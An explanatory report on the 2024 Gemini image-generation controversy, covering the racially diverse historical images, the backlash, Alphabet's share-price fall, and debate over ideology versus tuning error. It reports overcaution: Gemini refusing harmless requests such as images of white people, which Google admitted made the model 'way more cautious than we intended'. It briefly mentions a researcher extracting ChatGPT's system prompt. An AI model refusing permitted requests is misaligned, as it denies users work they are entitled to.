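# The political and market reaction to Gemini's diverse historical images, and the "woke AI" debate

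## The images, the attack on Google and Google's response

In February 2024, the image generator in Gemini, Google's AI chatbot, depicted white historical figures, including the US Founding Fathers, as racially diverse. It also refused some requests for images of white people. Elon Musk and conservative commentators accused Google of bias against white people, the share price of Google's parent company Alphabet fell, and Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people for six months. The episode has since become a standard example among critics of "woke AI", their term for AI they believe leans towards progressive views on race, sex and politics. A US executive order on federal AI purchases cited the episode in July 2025.

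"Woke" is a contested word. As the technology site VentureBeat explained during the row, African Americans coined it to describe people conscious of lasting racial inequality, and it later became a pejorative for overbearing political correctness. The argument over Gemini also drew on an existing American dispute about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) policies, which companies and universities use to try to widen representation and reduce discrimination.

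### The feature and the images

Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard on 1 February 2024 and renamed the chatbot Gemini a week later. According to the launch post, *Bard's latest updates*, the feature was free and available in English in most countries. Users typed a description, which the chatbot passed to Imagen 2, a Google text-to-image model. The post described filters against violent and sexually explicit content and against images of named people, but did not mention the ethnicity of the people in the pictures.

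Around 20 February, users of Musk's social network, X, began posting images from Gemini's image generator. Fortune (2024) reproduced a post from that day in its account of the racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers. A former Google employee posted the results for "an Australian woman" and "a German woman" and, Quartz reported, said it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. On 21 February another user, Frank J. Fleming, proposed a game of trying to get an image of a Caucasian male. Fleming had not yet succeeded, according to the post, which Morris (2024) reprinted in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*.

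One viral set of images, described in the Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024), came from @EndWokeness, a popular account on X. A prompt for a portrait of a Founding Father returned four men in colonial dress: a Native American in a traditional headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man. A request for a Viking produced a non-white man and a Black woman, and one for a pope produced an Indian woman and a Black man. Brown (2024), in *The Great Black Pope and Asian Nazi Debacle of 2024*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, wrote that the controversy began with these images. The Week's *Is Google's new AI bot 'woke'?* reported that the New York Post also asked for a pope and got a Southeast Asian woman and a Black man in vestments.

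Nobody outside Google could tell how often this happened. Before the pause, a Washington Post reporter tried six everyday requests, including an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple, and got images of white people. On 21 February a reporter at The Verge asked for the Founding Fathers; the screenshot in Robertson's *Google apologizes for 'missing the mark' after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* shows groups of almost entirely white men in white wigs. That test may have come too late to be informative, because VentureBeat reported that some users believed Google was already correcting the generator. The screenshots people posted are good evidence that the fault was real, which Google soon conceded, but poor evidence of how often it occurred, since people post startling results rather than ordinary ones.

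The refusals caused as much anger as the pictures. The technology site BGR reported that one user who asked for a white man received a reply that the request "specifies a particular ethnicity" and so conflicted with the aim of making inclusive images. According to Fox News' *Google executive's posts about 'white privilege'*, Fox News Digital reporters asked several times for a picture of a white person, and Gemini refused each time on the ground that such a picture "reinforces harmful stereotypes". By contrast, The Washington Times (2024) reported that requests about the achievements of Black historical figures readily brought up Maya Angelou and Barack Obama. VentureBeat described refusals triggered by subjects other than race, including German soldiers of the 1930s and a man in Tiananmen Square in 1989.

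Google reacted within days. On Wednesday 21 February it defended the variety of people in Gemini's pictures as "generally a good thing" but admitted that the feature was "missing the mark here". It paused the generation of images of people on Thursday and published a longer explanation on Friday. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) gives a day-by-day account.

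### What Google said had gone wrong

The explanation centered on tuning, which means adjustments that a developer makes after a model's main training, or in the product around it, to change how it responds. Developers tune image models for diversity because the models learn from pictures and captions on the web, mostly from the United States and Europe, and repeat the most common associations in them. Earlier generators had drawn chief executives only as white men, and the Washington Post found that one open model, Stable Diffusion XL, showed only non-white people as recipients of social services, although 63 percent of US food stamp recipients were white. OpenAI had already tuned an earlier version of its image tool for diversity in July 2022, for requests that did not specify race or gender.

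Google declined to answer the Washington Post's questions about its method. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, suggested two possibilities to the Post. Google might have added words to users' requests without showing them, so that a request for a "portrait of a chef" became one for a portrait of an Indigenous chef. Or the system might have made more images than it displayed, ranked them by skin tone and shown the darker-skinned people first. Both methods are applied after a model has been trained, and Mitchell thought developers would do better to choose the training data carefully from the start.

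Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who oversaw both the chatbot and Google's search engine, gave the official account on 23 February. Google had wanted the feature to work for users all over the world, wrote Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may well want to see a range of people. Someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that. He admitted two faults:

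- The tuning meant to vary the people in the pictures took no account of requests that "should clearly not show a range".
- Over time the model became "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

The first fault fits the images of the Founding Fathers and the popes, and the second fits the refusals. Raghavan apologised and said that Google had wanted neither inaccurate historical images nor refusals to depict any particular group. But he did not describe the instruction or filter that produced the range, explain what had made the model more cautious over time, or name anyone who had written or approved the tuning. These omissions left room for a long dispute over whether the images came from ideology or error.

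Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, went further in a memo to staff on 27 February. Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (2024) reproduces the full text, in which Pichai wrote that some of Gemini's responses "have offended our users and shown bias". He called this "completely unacceptable" and promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Raghavan's post had not used the word "bias", and critics could fairly take Pichai's use of it as a concession, although a biased output does not by itself show what anyone intended. In early March, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin also conceded that the company had "messed up" image generation and blamed insufficient testing.

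The repair took much longer than Google expected. Demis Hassabis, the head of its research unit Google DeepMind, said on 26 February that images of people would return within a couple of weeks. When Brown asked the chatbot for a Black Viking for Reason's June issue, the response was still a message that Google was working on the feature. Images of people returned only at the end of August 2024, with a newer model, Imagen 3. Google announced in *New in Gemini* that paying subscribers would get them first, in English. It cited better test sets, red-teaming and "clear product principles", and ruled out photorealistic images of identifiable people and any depiction of minors.

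### How the backlash grew

Conservatives had accused AI companies of building liberal chatbots since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the Gemini pictures gave them an example that anyone could understand at a glance. Musk and the psychologist and YouTuber Jordan Peterson shared the early posts with their large followings, and on Thursday 22 February the New York Post, a conservative tabloid, put one of the images on its front page. The next day the Fox News host Jesse Watters wrote on X that Gemini "hates white people". The criticism also spread beyond the right's usual outlets. The pollster Nate Silver ranked Gemini among the most disastrous product launches in Silicon Valley's history, and Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, urged Google to consider replacing its leaders, including Pichai. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee,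 then asked Alphabet for its documents on Gemini's content rules, and Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, also sought internal documents.

Musk was the most vocal critic, and his accusations grew broader by the day. According to SlashGear's *Elon Musk Escalates His War With Google After Latest AI Accusations*, he wrote on 22 February that "the woke mind virus is killing Western Civilization" and that Google's search results, Facebook, Instagram and Wikipedia had the same problem. The same day he said he was glad that Google had "overplayed their hand", because the images had exposed its "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming". On 23 February he replied to a picture of a Black George Washington that the problem was "Google search too". NDTV (2024) collected these last two posts, along with one calling the matter "extremely concerning" that actually came from a parody account.

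Musk then said that a senior Google executive had telephoned him and promised a fix within a few months. He said he had replied that Google's "woke bureaucratic blob" might not allow it. He wrote that nothing would change unless "those who caused this" left Google. DT Next reported a post in which he called it "extremely alarming" that Gemini would be central to every Google product and YouTube. Musk is the only source for the reported telephone calls.

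Musk also had a commercial interest in criticizing Gemini. His company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that X offered in direct competition with Gemini and that xAI promoted for its "rebellious streak", as The Wall Street Journal's *Google Mired in Controversy Over AI Chatbot Push* (2024) noted. Brown observed that Musk had presented Grok as an antidote to left-leaning AI. Google conceded the central facts of the criticism, but Musk's interest is a reason for care with the claims it did not concede, especially those about motive.

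### The criticism of Jack Krawczyk

Much of the anger was directed at Jack Krawczyk, who led product development for Bard and then Gemini. He had presented the new image feature to the public on 1 February, in a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Google Bard gets image generation and a more capable Gemini Pro*. He was also the first Google leader to respond on X. In his statement of 21 February, he admitted "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" and promised an immediate fix. But he defended Google's aim of designing its image generation "to reflect our global user base", and said it would continue to do so for open-ended requests. He wrote that historical subjects had "more nuance" and that Google would tune further to allow for it. Raghavan took much the same position two days later.

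By then critics had searched Krawczyk's account. The New York Post's *'White privilege is f–king real'* (2024) reported some of his old posts on 22 February, and other outlets repeated them from screenshots, often with the word "allegedly". Fox Business' *Google Gemini backlash exposes comments from employees* gave dates for two. On 13 April 2018 he wrote, in coarse terms, that white privilege is real, and told readers to recognise bias rather than "act guilty about it". On 20 January 2021 he praised President Biden's inaugural address for "acknowledging systemic racism". A third post described his emotion at voting for Biden and Kamala Harris. Google hired Krawczyk in 2020, and most of the circulated posts were older than that, according to the Washington Times. None of these three posts concerns image generation.

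Musk singled out Krawczyk by name. "This nut is a big part of why Google's AI is so racist & sexist," he wrote in a post dated 23 February, after insisting that he was not picking on "some rando". Krawczyk had reportedly made his X account private the day before. CNBC's *Google Gemini product lead retreats from social media* (2024) reported that he later removed identifying details from his social media profiles after online harassment, but kept his title and continued to work on Gemini. CNBC also wrote that critics had claimed "without evidence" that he had an "anti-white" agenda.

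None of these reports shows that Krawczyk designed the faulty tuning. It was fair to question him about the goal of varied images, since he was answerable for the product and his own statement supported that goal. Attributing the fault to his opinions was an inference, which BGR's writer made openly, arguing that the old posts cast doubt on AI "trained and steered by people like" him. Supporting that inference would require knowing who set the tuning and on what instructions, which Google never disclosed. Krawczyk later moved to Meta, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini product lead joins Meta AI* quoted his view that people do not want "a sanctimonious assistant" and that an assistant should not tell them what to think.

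### From pictures to text

Over the weekend of 24 and 25 February, the row spread to Gemini's written answers, which Raghavan's account of the image tuning did not cover. These answers come from a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text to answer in ordinary language. In the most notorious exchange, a user asked who had done more harm to society, "Elon tweeting memes or Hitler", and Gemini replied that it was not possible to say. BGR's *Social Justice Activism Has Made Google Gemini Into A Laughingstock* (2024) gives a fuller, slightly less stark version of the answer, which mentions that Hitler's actions "led to the deaths of millions of people" but leaves the verdict to each individual.

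Silver wrote on 25 February that he had reproduced the answer, in a post that Stratechery (2024) carried. The Wall Street Journal could not reproduce it on the Monday with the paid version of Gemini. Both reports could be true, because chatbots can vary their replies and Google was changing Gemini's. Gemini's reply did change in a similar case. Asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, it at first replied that it was "difficult to say definitively". A few days later it answered the same question by stating plainly that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths, according to NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*. Yash Sheth, a former Google employee who co-founded an AI start-up, told the Journal that rival chatbots could give similarly controversial answers to the same prompts. The text answers still mattered to the critics' case,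 because they made the images look less like an isolated slip in one feature. Pichai's memo covered both the text answers and the images.

In India the complaint came from a government minister. A journalist had posted a screenshot in which Gemini, asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, answered that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". The main objection was that Gemini had reportedly given no clear answer to similar questions about other leaders, including Donald Trump. On 23 February Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for electronics and information technology, called the answer a direct violation of Rule 3(1)(b) of India's rules for internet intermediaries and of "several provisions of the Criminal code", as NewsDrum's *Netizens allege bias in Google AI tool's response on Modi* (2024) reported. Chandrasekhar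 was applying to a chatbot's own output a rule that required platforms to restrain their users from posting certain kinds of false information, including claims about government business that an official fact-checking unit had marked as false.

Google replied that it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and politics. The minister answered that platforms were not exempt from the law. He then said developers must get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users AI models that were still being tested, a demand that alarmed start-ups, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*. The government's March 2024 advisory, described in the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024), also told companies to label AI systems as fallible and use a consent pop-up to warn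 users of possible errors. Within weeks of the complaint, with a national election due to begin in April, Google restricted which election questions Gemini would answer in India.

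## What the fall in Alphabet's share price shows

On Monday 26 February 2024, four days after Google paused Gemini's images of people, Alphabet's shares fell by about 4.5%, much more than the market that day. News reports immediately linked the two events, and headlines put the loss at anything from $70 billion to more than $96 billion. Investors may have been reacting to bias in the images, but the evidence fits better with a broader fear that Google was falling behind in AI.

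### How much Alphabet lost

Alphabet has two classes of listed shares, which trade at slightly different prices. The class A shares, which carry votes, closed at $137.57 on the Monday, down 4.44%, according to MarketBeat's *Alphabet (GOOGL) Stock Chart & Stock Price History* (2024). The class C shares, which carry no votes, closed at $138.75, down 4.5%. Some reports confused the two. For example, *Alphabet, Google's parent company, faces $90 billion market value fall* (Dan-Awoh, 2024) gave the class C price next to the class A ticker symbol.

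These are the class A prices from MarketBeat for the days around the fall:

| Date (2024) | Class A close | Change | Gemini news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tue 20 Feb | $141.12 | +0.43% | Users begin posting the images |
| Wed 21 Feb | $142.55 | +1.01% | Google admits "missing the mark" |
| Thu 22 Feb | $144.09 | +1.08% | Google pauses images of people |
| Fri 23 Feb | $143.96 | −0.09% | Raghavan explains the fault |
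| Mon 26 Feb | $137.57 | −4.44% | The row has spread to text answers |
| Tue 27 Feb | $138.88 | +0.95% | Pichai writes to staff |
| Wed 28 Feb | $136.38 | −1.80% | The press covers Pichai's memo |

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Alphabet was worth roughly $1.8 trillion before the fall, and 4.5% of that is about $81 billion. The published figures vary around this sum, mostly because they cover different periods:

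- **$70 billion.** Bloomberg's *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google's AI offerings* reported a loss of "more than $70 billion" while trading was still going on. Fox Business' *Google parent company value plummets losing $70 billion after Gemini AI scandal* took a similar figure from MarketWatch. It is a minimum, and later reports that dropped the words "more than" understated the loss.
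- **$80 billion.** This is the full day's loss as given in Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Faces 'Clear and Present Danger' of Falling Short in AI* (2024), and it agrees with the sum above.
- **$90 billion.** Forbes gave this figure for the Monday, according to the summary in Best of AI's *Google's Gemini Headaches Spur $90 Billion Selloff* (2024), alongside a fall of 4.5%. But $90 billion is 5% of $1.8 trillion, so the number looks too high for one day.
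- **$96.9 billion.** Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* used Dow Jones data to measure the loss since the pause on 22 February, from $1.798 trillion to $1.702 trillion. That is a fall of 5.4%. The class A closing prices fell by the same percentage between Thursday 22 February and Wednesday 28 February, so those are probably the dates it compared.

The best figure for the one-day fall is $80 billion. The $96.9 billion figure is also sound, but not as a measure of a single day's loss.

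### What subtracting the market's move can establish

Share prices often fall together, so a first check is to compare Alphabet with the market. Fox Business reported that over the longer period the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost 0.3%, and the Nasdaq Composite, which leans towards technology, lost 0.6%. Alphabet's shares fell about five percentage points more than either index. If they had matched the indexes, the company's market value would have fallen by roughly $5 billion to $11 billion.

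The result for Monday alone is similar. The S&P 500 slipped 0.4% and the Nasdaq 0.1%, according to Quartz's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/26/2024* (2024), so Alphabet fell at least four percentage points more than either index. By contrast, Alphabet's smaller fall on Wednesday came when technology shares were generally weak. The chipmaker Nvidia lost 1.3%, and Newser's *Bumble Tumbles, Bitcoin Surges* (2024) listed Nvidia and Alphabet among the stocks that pulled the market down most.

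Subtracting the index's change from Alphabet's shows that a general market decline did not cause most of the loss. The remaining four or five percentage points reflect everything investors learned or came to believe about Alphabet in those days, together with ordinary fluctuation. The comparison with the index cannot show how much of the loss was due to the images, the text answers or doubts about Google's strategy.

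Economists use a more careful version of the same method, called an event study. From several months of earlier data they estimate how a share normally moves with the market, usually with a simple formula:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here β measures how strongly the share responds to the market, and α is its average return on days when the market does not move. The "abnormal return" is the actual return minus the expected one. Economists compare it with the share's usual daily variation to judge whether chance could explain it.

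There appears to be no academic event study of the fall in Alphabet's share price after the Gemini controversy. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) mentions a drop of more than $100 billion in Alphabet's value as an example of what AI incidents can cost companies, but it does not estimate how much of the drop any incident caused. Even an event study would measure only the abnormal return, not investors' reasons for selling.

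Daily prices give a rough idea of how unusual the February fall was. Between 24 January and 24 April 2024, Alphabet's class A shares moved by more than 4% on only three days. They fell 7.5% on 31 January and 4.44% on 26 February, and rose 4.6% on 18 March. The February fall is therefore unlikely to have been due to chance. But the January fall was larger, and it happened the day before Google launched the image feature.

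### Bias or competence

One explanation is that investors were punishing Google for a bias scandal that could lose it users' trust. Among the analysts quoted at the time, Ben Reitzes of Melius Research came closest to this view. In a research note that Bloomberg quoted on the day of the fall, he warned of a perception that Google was "an unreliable source for AI". He wrote that competitors would benefit more if many users became worried about "Google's hallucinations and bias" (hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact). In the memo that Hetzner (2024) quoted at length in *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*, Pichai also raised the issue of trust, describing helpful, accurate and unbiased information as the reason people trust Google's products.

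The other explanation is that investors took the episode as a sign that Google was failing at AI, which left its search business exposed. Tom Graff, who heads investments at the financial planning firm Facet, called the risk that Alphabet would fall behind "a clear and present danger" in the full version of Bloomberg's analysis, republished by TechCentral. Analysts expected Google to earn nearly $200 billion from search that year, and most of Alphabet's profits came from that business. If another company built a better search engine on AI, much of that income would be at risk. Philip Lawlor of Wilshire Indexes said that a company without a credible product faced a question of "survivability".

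Reitzes shared this fear. He had already argued that AI would change how people search, and thought this would create openings for competitors even without concerns about bias. Mark Shmulik of Bernstein was more optimistic. He compared Google to a bodybuilder who has been told his muscles are all show and who keeps picking fights and losing them. But he expected the company to be in the best position to combine AI answers with ordinary search results once consumers trusted such answers. Graff, Lawlor and Shmulik did not mention bias in the remarks that Bloomberg published.

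The explanations based on bias and competence overlap, because a chatbot that gives biased answers also works badly. But a mistake by a Google chatbot with no political content should have hurt the share price much less if investors cared about bias, while it could have hurt it just as much if they cared about competence.

The fall of February 2023 is close to a test of this. Google had just presented Bard, Gemini's predecessor, with a promotional video in which the chatbot credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile had in fact taken the first such picture in 2004, as Bove (2023) explained in *A robot's $100 billion error*. Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% on 8 February, the day Reuters reported the mistake, and by as much as a further 5.1% during trading the next day, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet's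 US$100 billion stock swoon shows AI stakes are rising*. The shares therefore fell more after an error about astronomy, which had no bearing on race or politics, than after the Gemini images.

The comparison is limited because nobody can be sure that the Bard error caused the whole of the 2023 fall either, and because investors knew less about Google's AI then, so a single mistake may have carried more weight. But other episodes fit the same pattern. The shares rallied in May 2023 after Google presented new AI tools, and Fortune (2023) quoted Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley describing an "AI overhang" that had been weighing on the stock. They rose again in December 2023, when Google released the first Gemini model to good reviews. Microsoft's share price, by contrast, held up through its own AI controversies. Bloomberg's analysis attributed this to the small size of Microsoft's search business,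 as Bing had about 3.4% of worldwide searches and Google about 91%.

The timing is harder to interpret. The images were widespread on X by 21 February, and the pause and the New York Post's front page followed on the 22nd. Investors normally react to public news within hours, yet the class A shares rose 2% between the close on Tuesday 20 February and the close on Friday. This counts against the idea that the images or the pause were enough to set off the selling, but does not rule it out, because the whole market was strong that week. Nvidia had just added more market value than any company in history, as Hetzner noted, and enthusiasm for AI shares may have hidden some early selling of Alphabet.

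By Monday, the row had spread to Gemini's text answers and Google's search engine. That day, Reitzes issued his note, Thompson called for new leadership and Hassabis estimated when the feature would return. These events could have made investors worry about the whole company rather than a fault in one feature. But that worry could have been about either bias or incompetence, since the text answers seemed to show both.

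In other news that day, Quartz reported strong profits at Domino's Pizza, Amazon's entry into the Dow Jones index, record highs for Japanese shares and a quiet bond market. None of these would explain a fall of more than 4% in Alphabet alone. The Gemini row probably triggered much of the selling, and the selling was probably heavy because investors were already nervous about Google's place in AI. The share price cannot show that they objected to the politics of the images.

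### Calls for Pichai to resign

The fall turned attention to Pichai, and others besides Thompson questioned his position. Outlook Business' *Gemini AI* reported that Samir Arora, founder of the investment firm Helios Capital, said Pichai should consider stepping down. A columnist for TheWrap wrote that this was the worst moment of Pichai's tenure and that more people than ever wanted him out, and quoted an employee who said morale was the lowest he had seen.

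The business case against Pichai rested largely on Google's record in AI. ITPro's *Sundar Pichai could be on the ropes at Google* (2024) described a pattern of missteps that began before the images. ChatGPT's release had surprised Google in late 2022, Bard's launch had gone badly, and Microsoft's shares had gained 57% in 2023 as investors rewarded its progress in AI. In favor of keeping him, the article cited the growth in Google's annual sales from $75 billion in 2015 to more than $307 billion in 2023. Pichai was still chief executive when Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025.

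### The recovery

The shares kept falling for another week. On 6 March the class A shares closed at $131.40, their lowest close of the year and almost 9% below their level on the day of the pause. They first closed above the pause-day level on 18 March, at $147.68, three weeks after the initial fall. Investors had therefore regained their confidence more than five months before Google restored images of people at the end of August. The shares ended 2024 at $189.30, up 37% over the year, according to ConvexTrade's *Alphabet (GOOGL) in 2024*.

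Opinion of Google's AI then reversed. After the launch of Gemini 3, Nvidia lost as much as $250 billion in market value in one morning. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Markets wipe $250 billion off Nvidia as they digest Google's revenge*, presented the loss as a reaction to Google's success. Alphabet's shares reached a record of $408.61 on 18 May 2026, according to INDmoney's *Google Stock Down 10%* (2026).

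Doubts about AI could still hurt Alphabet's shares. On 22 June 2026 they fell about 5% after two prominent AI researchers left for rivals, including Noam Shazeer, who had co-led the Gemini models. IBTimes UK's *Google Loses Top AI Talent to Rivals* put the loss in market value at $264 billion. The percentage fall was only slightly larger than in February 2024, but the dollar loss was about three times as large because the company was worth far more by 2026.

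A wider sell-off in AI shares pushed Alphabet down to $238.05 in November 2026, before it rebounded by about 15%, according to the German market report *Alphabet-Aktie +15%* (2026). Even the November low was about 65% above the price on the day Google paused the images. dpa-AFX's *AKTIE IM FOKUS* (2026) reported that by 2 December the shares were under pressure again, with investors worried about the cost of Alphabet's AI investments.

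## Whether the images showed ideology or a tuning error

Both explanations are partly right. Google made a choice about values when it decided to vary the people in its pictures, but the evidence suggests that it carried out that choice carelessly rather than setting out to rewrite history. Nobody outside the company knows whether its staff missed the fault because they shared the same politics.

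### The case for ideology

The critics' best evidence was that Gemini's faults all seemed to lean the same way, which random faults should not do. Gemini refused requests for images of white people but not of people of other races. The New York Times opinion column *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024) says it would show pictures of Lenin but not of Hitler. Tim Carney of the Washington Examiner got it to write an argument for having no children but not one for having a large family.

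Thompson listed more examples in Stratechery. Gemini would not help promote meat or write a brief about fossil fuels, and it described effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress, as a violent ideology. Thompson thought the answers consistently reflected what Silver had called "the politics of the median member of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors".

At first, when the row was only about images, Thompson made the milder charge that Google was timid and had over-tuned its models for fear of bad press. The text answers changed his mind, because he thought a timid company would not let its chatbot give contentious opinions so openly. He then blamed company culture, citing the organizational scholar Edgar Schein, who argued that a firm's basic assumptions become so familiar that nobody debates them. He compared Google to Microsoft, whose employees paraded a mock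 hearse for the iPhone when they finished Windows Phone 7, a product he thought was already doomed. In his view, a monopoly had shielded Microsoft from reality, and Google's monopoly in search had led it to think it should tell users what to believe.

The critics also asked why nobody had caught the fault. Silver pointed out that a request for Vikings or ice hockey players was "the base case, not an edge case", so even casual testing should have exposed the problem. The Wall Street Journal's editorial *Google's Artificial Intelligence* (2024) blamed "groupthink". Quillette's *Google and the Gemini Debacle* (2024) suggested how that might work: Google's culture discouraged politically incorrect remarks, and an employee who noticed the fault had little to gain by raising it.

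Some former employees agreed. Shaun Maguire, once a partner at Google Ventures, said in The Free Press that a "broken culture" keeps producing broken products (quoted in HotAir's *Former Google Insiders*, 2024). But he worked in investment, so his remarks are better evidence about the company's atmosphere than about how Gemini was built.

Users chose which of these answers to post, as they did with the images, so the pattern is weaker than it looks. Some of the answers also have a less political explanation. The Journal's board acknowledged that Gemini's evasive moral answers might have been meant to "duck political controversy", and a chatbot that avoids all judgments would decline to choose between Musk and Hitler. Carney's example is harder to explain this way, because Gemini took one side and refused the other.

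### The case for error

The opposing case begins with the skew in earlier image models. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 drew white men 97% of the time when asked for a "CEO" or "director", according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities. Google knew of such problems in its own models. The researchers who built the first Imagen warned in 2022 of "social and cultural exclusion and bias" and gave this as a reason for not releasing it, according to the Associated Press' *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*. Early prototypes of Gemini's image generator also produced racial stereotypes, according to Android Authority's (2025) summary of a WIRED investigation. Google therefore had a practical reason to correct the pictures before launch, regardless of its staff's politics.

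The correction appears to have been crude. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* reported that the chatbot rewrote users' requests to add diversity, one of the methods Mitchell had suggested. A system that adds the same words to every request will add them to "a Founding Father" as well as "a teacher". Platformer attributed the refusals to draw white men to the same rewriting, which would make them a side effect rather than a separate policy.

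OpenAI used a similar method. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis got ChatGPT to reveal its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user types anything. Semafor's *Google's AI problems expose deeper industry dilemma* quoted one of those instructions, "use all different descents with equal probability". Google's goal was therefore common in the industry, and the company's politics alone cannot explain why its product failed so conspicuously.

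The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Gemini "lousy software". In *Has Google gone too woke?*, he wrote that a sensible system would draw chief executives of the 1950s differently from those of today, and would ask the user which they wanted if it was unsure. He thought the AI of 2024 could not make these distinctions reliably. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, doubted that Google could fix the feature within weeks, because there was "no single answer to what the outputs should be". She told Kleinman, in *Why Google's 'woke' AI problem won't be an easy fix*, that one option was to ask users how diverse they wanted a picture to be, but Kleinman saw obvious problems with that too.

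Google was also in a hurry. Sissie Hsiao, who led the team behind Bard and Gemini, said the company had wanted "quality over speed, but fast", Quartz reported. Haste could explain poor testing even if ideology played no part. It explains this gap in testing less fully, because a tester could have asked for a picture of a Viking in a few seconds.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Much of the argument came from treating three separate claims as one. Google did deliberately vary the people shown for open-ended requests, as Raghavan and Krawczyk both said. Critics can fairly object to that goal, which defenders cannot dismiss as a glitch.

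The claim that Google meant to falsify history has little support. Google denied it, and nobody has produced an instruction to change the race of historical figures. The Black and Asian Nazi-era soldiers also count against it, since they served no obvious progressive purpose and embarrassed the company. A general instruction that ignored context would explain both the soldiers and the popes. The wording of Google's instruction would largely settle this. The critics would be right if it required varying people in historical scenes, but oversight would be much more likely if it did not mention history.

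The claim that shared politics hid the fault is a plausible inference, because people are slow to question results that suit their assumptions, but the direct evidence is thin and partly contradictory. Pirate Wires' *Google's Culture of Fear*, which relied on interviews with employees, alleged that Google knew before the launch that Gemini's "DEI worldview" was harming its performance. If that is true, groupthink did not hide the problem, and it is unclear why managers released the product anyway.

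Google has not published test results, bug reports or notes from the launch review. These would show whether anyone had tried historical requests or complained, and what answer they got. A complaint dismissed as politically unwelcome would support Thompson, while one postponed to meet a deadline would support the view that Google rushed the launch.

### An experiment on diversity instructions

Later in 2024, Wan, Wu and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested whether a general request for diversity is enough to make historical pictures less accurate. Their paper, *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, used 756 test cases, 600 on race and 156 on gender. Each case named a historical event and a group of people who took part in it, and listed their races or genders. OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed the events and filled in the races or genders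 from Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 of the cases and found about 93% of these answers correct.

The researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw the faces of each group, with and without an added instruction. The instruction either asked for people from diverse groups or suggested that anyone could belong to the group, whatever their race or gender. A program called FairFace then sorted the faces into seven racial categories or two genders.

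Accuracy was the share of categories that a picture correctly included or left out. The researchers also measured how far the diversity in a picture exceeded the historical record:

excess diversity = (groups in the picture − groups in the record) ÷ possible groups

For example, a picture with three races where the record has only one would score (3 − 1) ÷ 7, or about 29%. These are the results for DALL-E 3 on race:

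| Instruction added | Accuracy | Excess diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 19.0% |
| "Diverse groups" | 56.6% | 28.4% |
| "Anyone could belong" | 56.4% | 31.0% |
| "Diverse groups" plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 15.0% |
| "Anyone could belong" plus facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 14.4% |

Either instruction lowered DALL-E 3's accuracy by more than eight percentage points and Stable Diffusion's by three to five. The paper's headline figure, a 182% average rise in excess diversity, is much more dramatic, but it comes mostly from the gender cases, where DALL-E 3 started from only 5%. The gender scores for one instruction are also identical for the two image models, which looks like a copying error, so the race figures are a safer guide.

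The experiment supports the tuning-error explanation, because instructions that did not mention changing history still made historical pictures less accurate. It also shows that the instructions were only part of the problem, since DALL-E 3 got about a third of the racial categories wrong without them.

The last two rows of the table suggest that a better design could have kept Google's goal and avoided many of the errors, at least in models like DALL-E 3. When a language model first looked up who had taken part and added those facts to the request, accuracy rose above its starting level even with the diversity instruction in place. Telling the language model to think step by step was less reliable. In some cases its output correctly stated that only men had taken part in an event, then laid out a plan to change that. Wan and colleagues could not test Gemini itself, because Google had paused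 its images of people.

### Political slant in chatbots' text

Since the row over Gemini's text answers, researchers and companies have tried to measure political slant in chatbots' answers. Most of these tests find that chatbots lean left, but the results differ on which ones do and by how much.

In the largest test, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University showed 10,007 Americans answers from 24 models to 30 political questions, without naming the models. The participants compared answers in pairs and made 180,126 judgments in all, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Harrison (2025) wrote in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as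 left-leaning. Participants saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they rated the least slanted. Telling a model to be neutral made its answers seem less biased, and users trusted them more.

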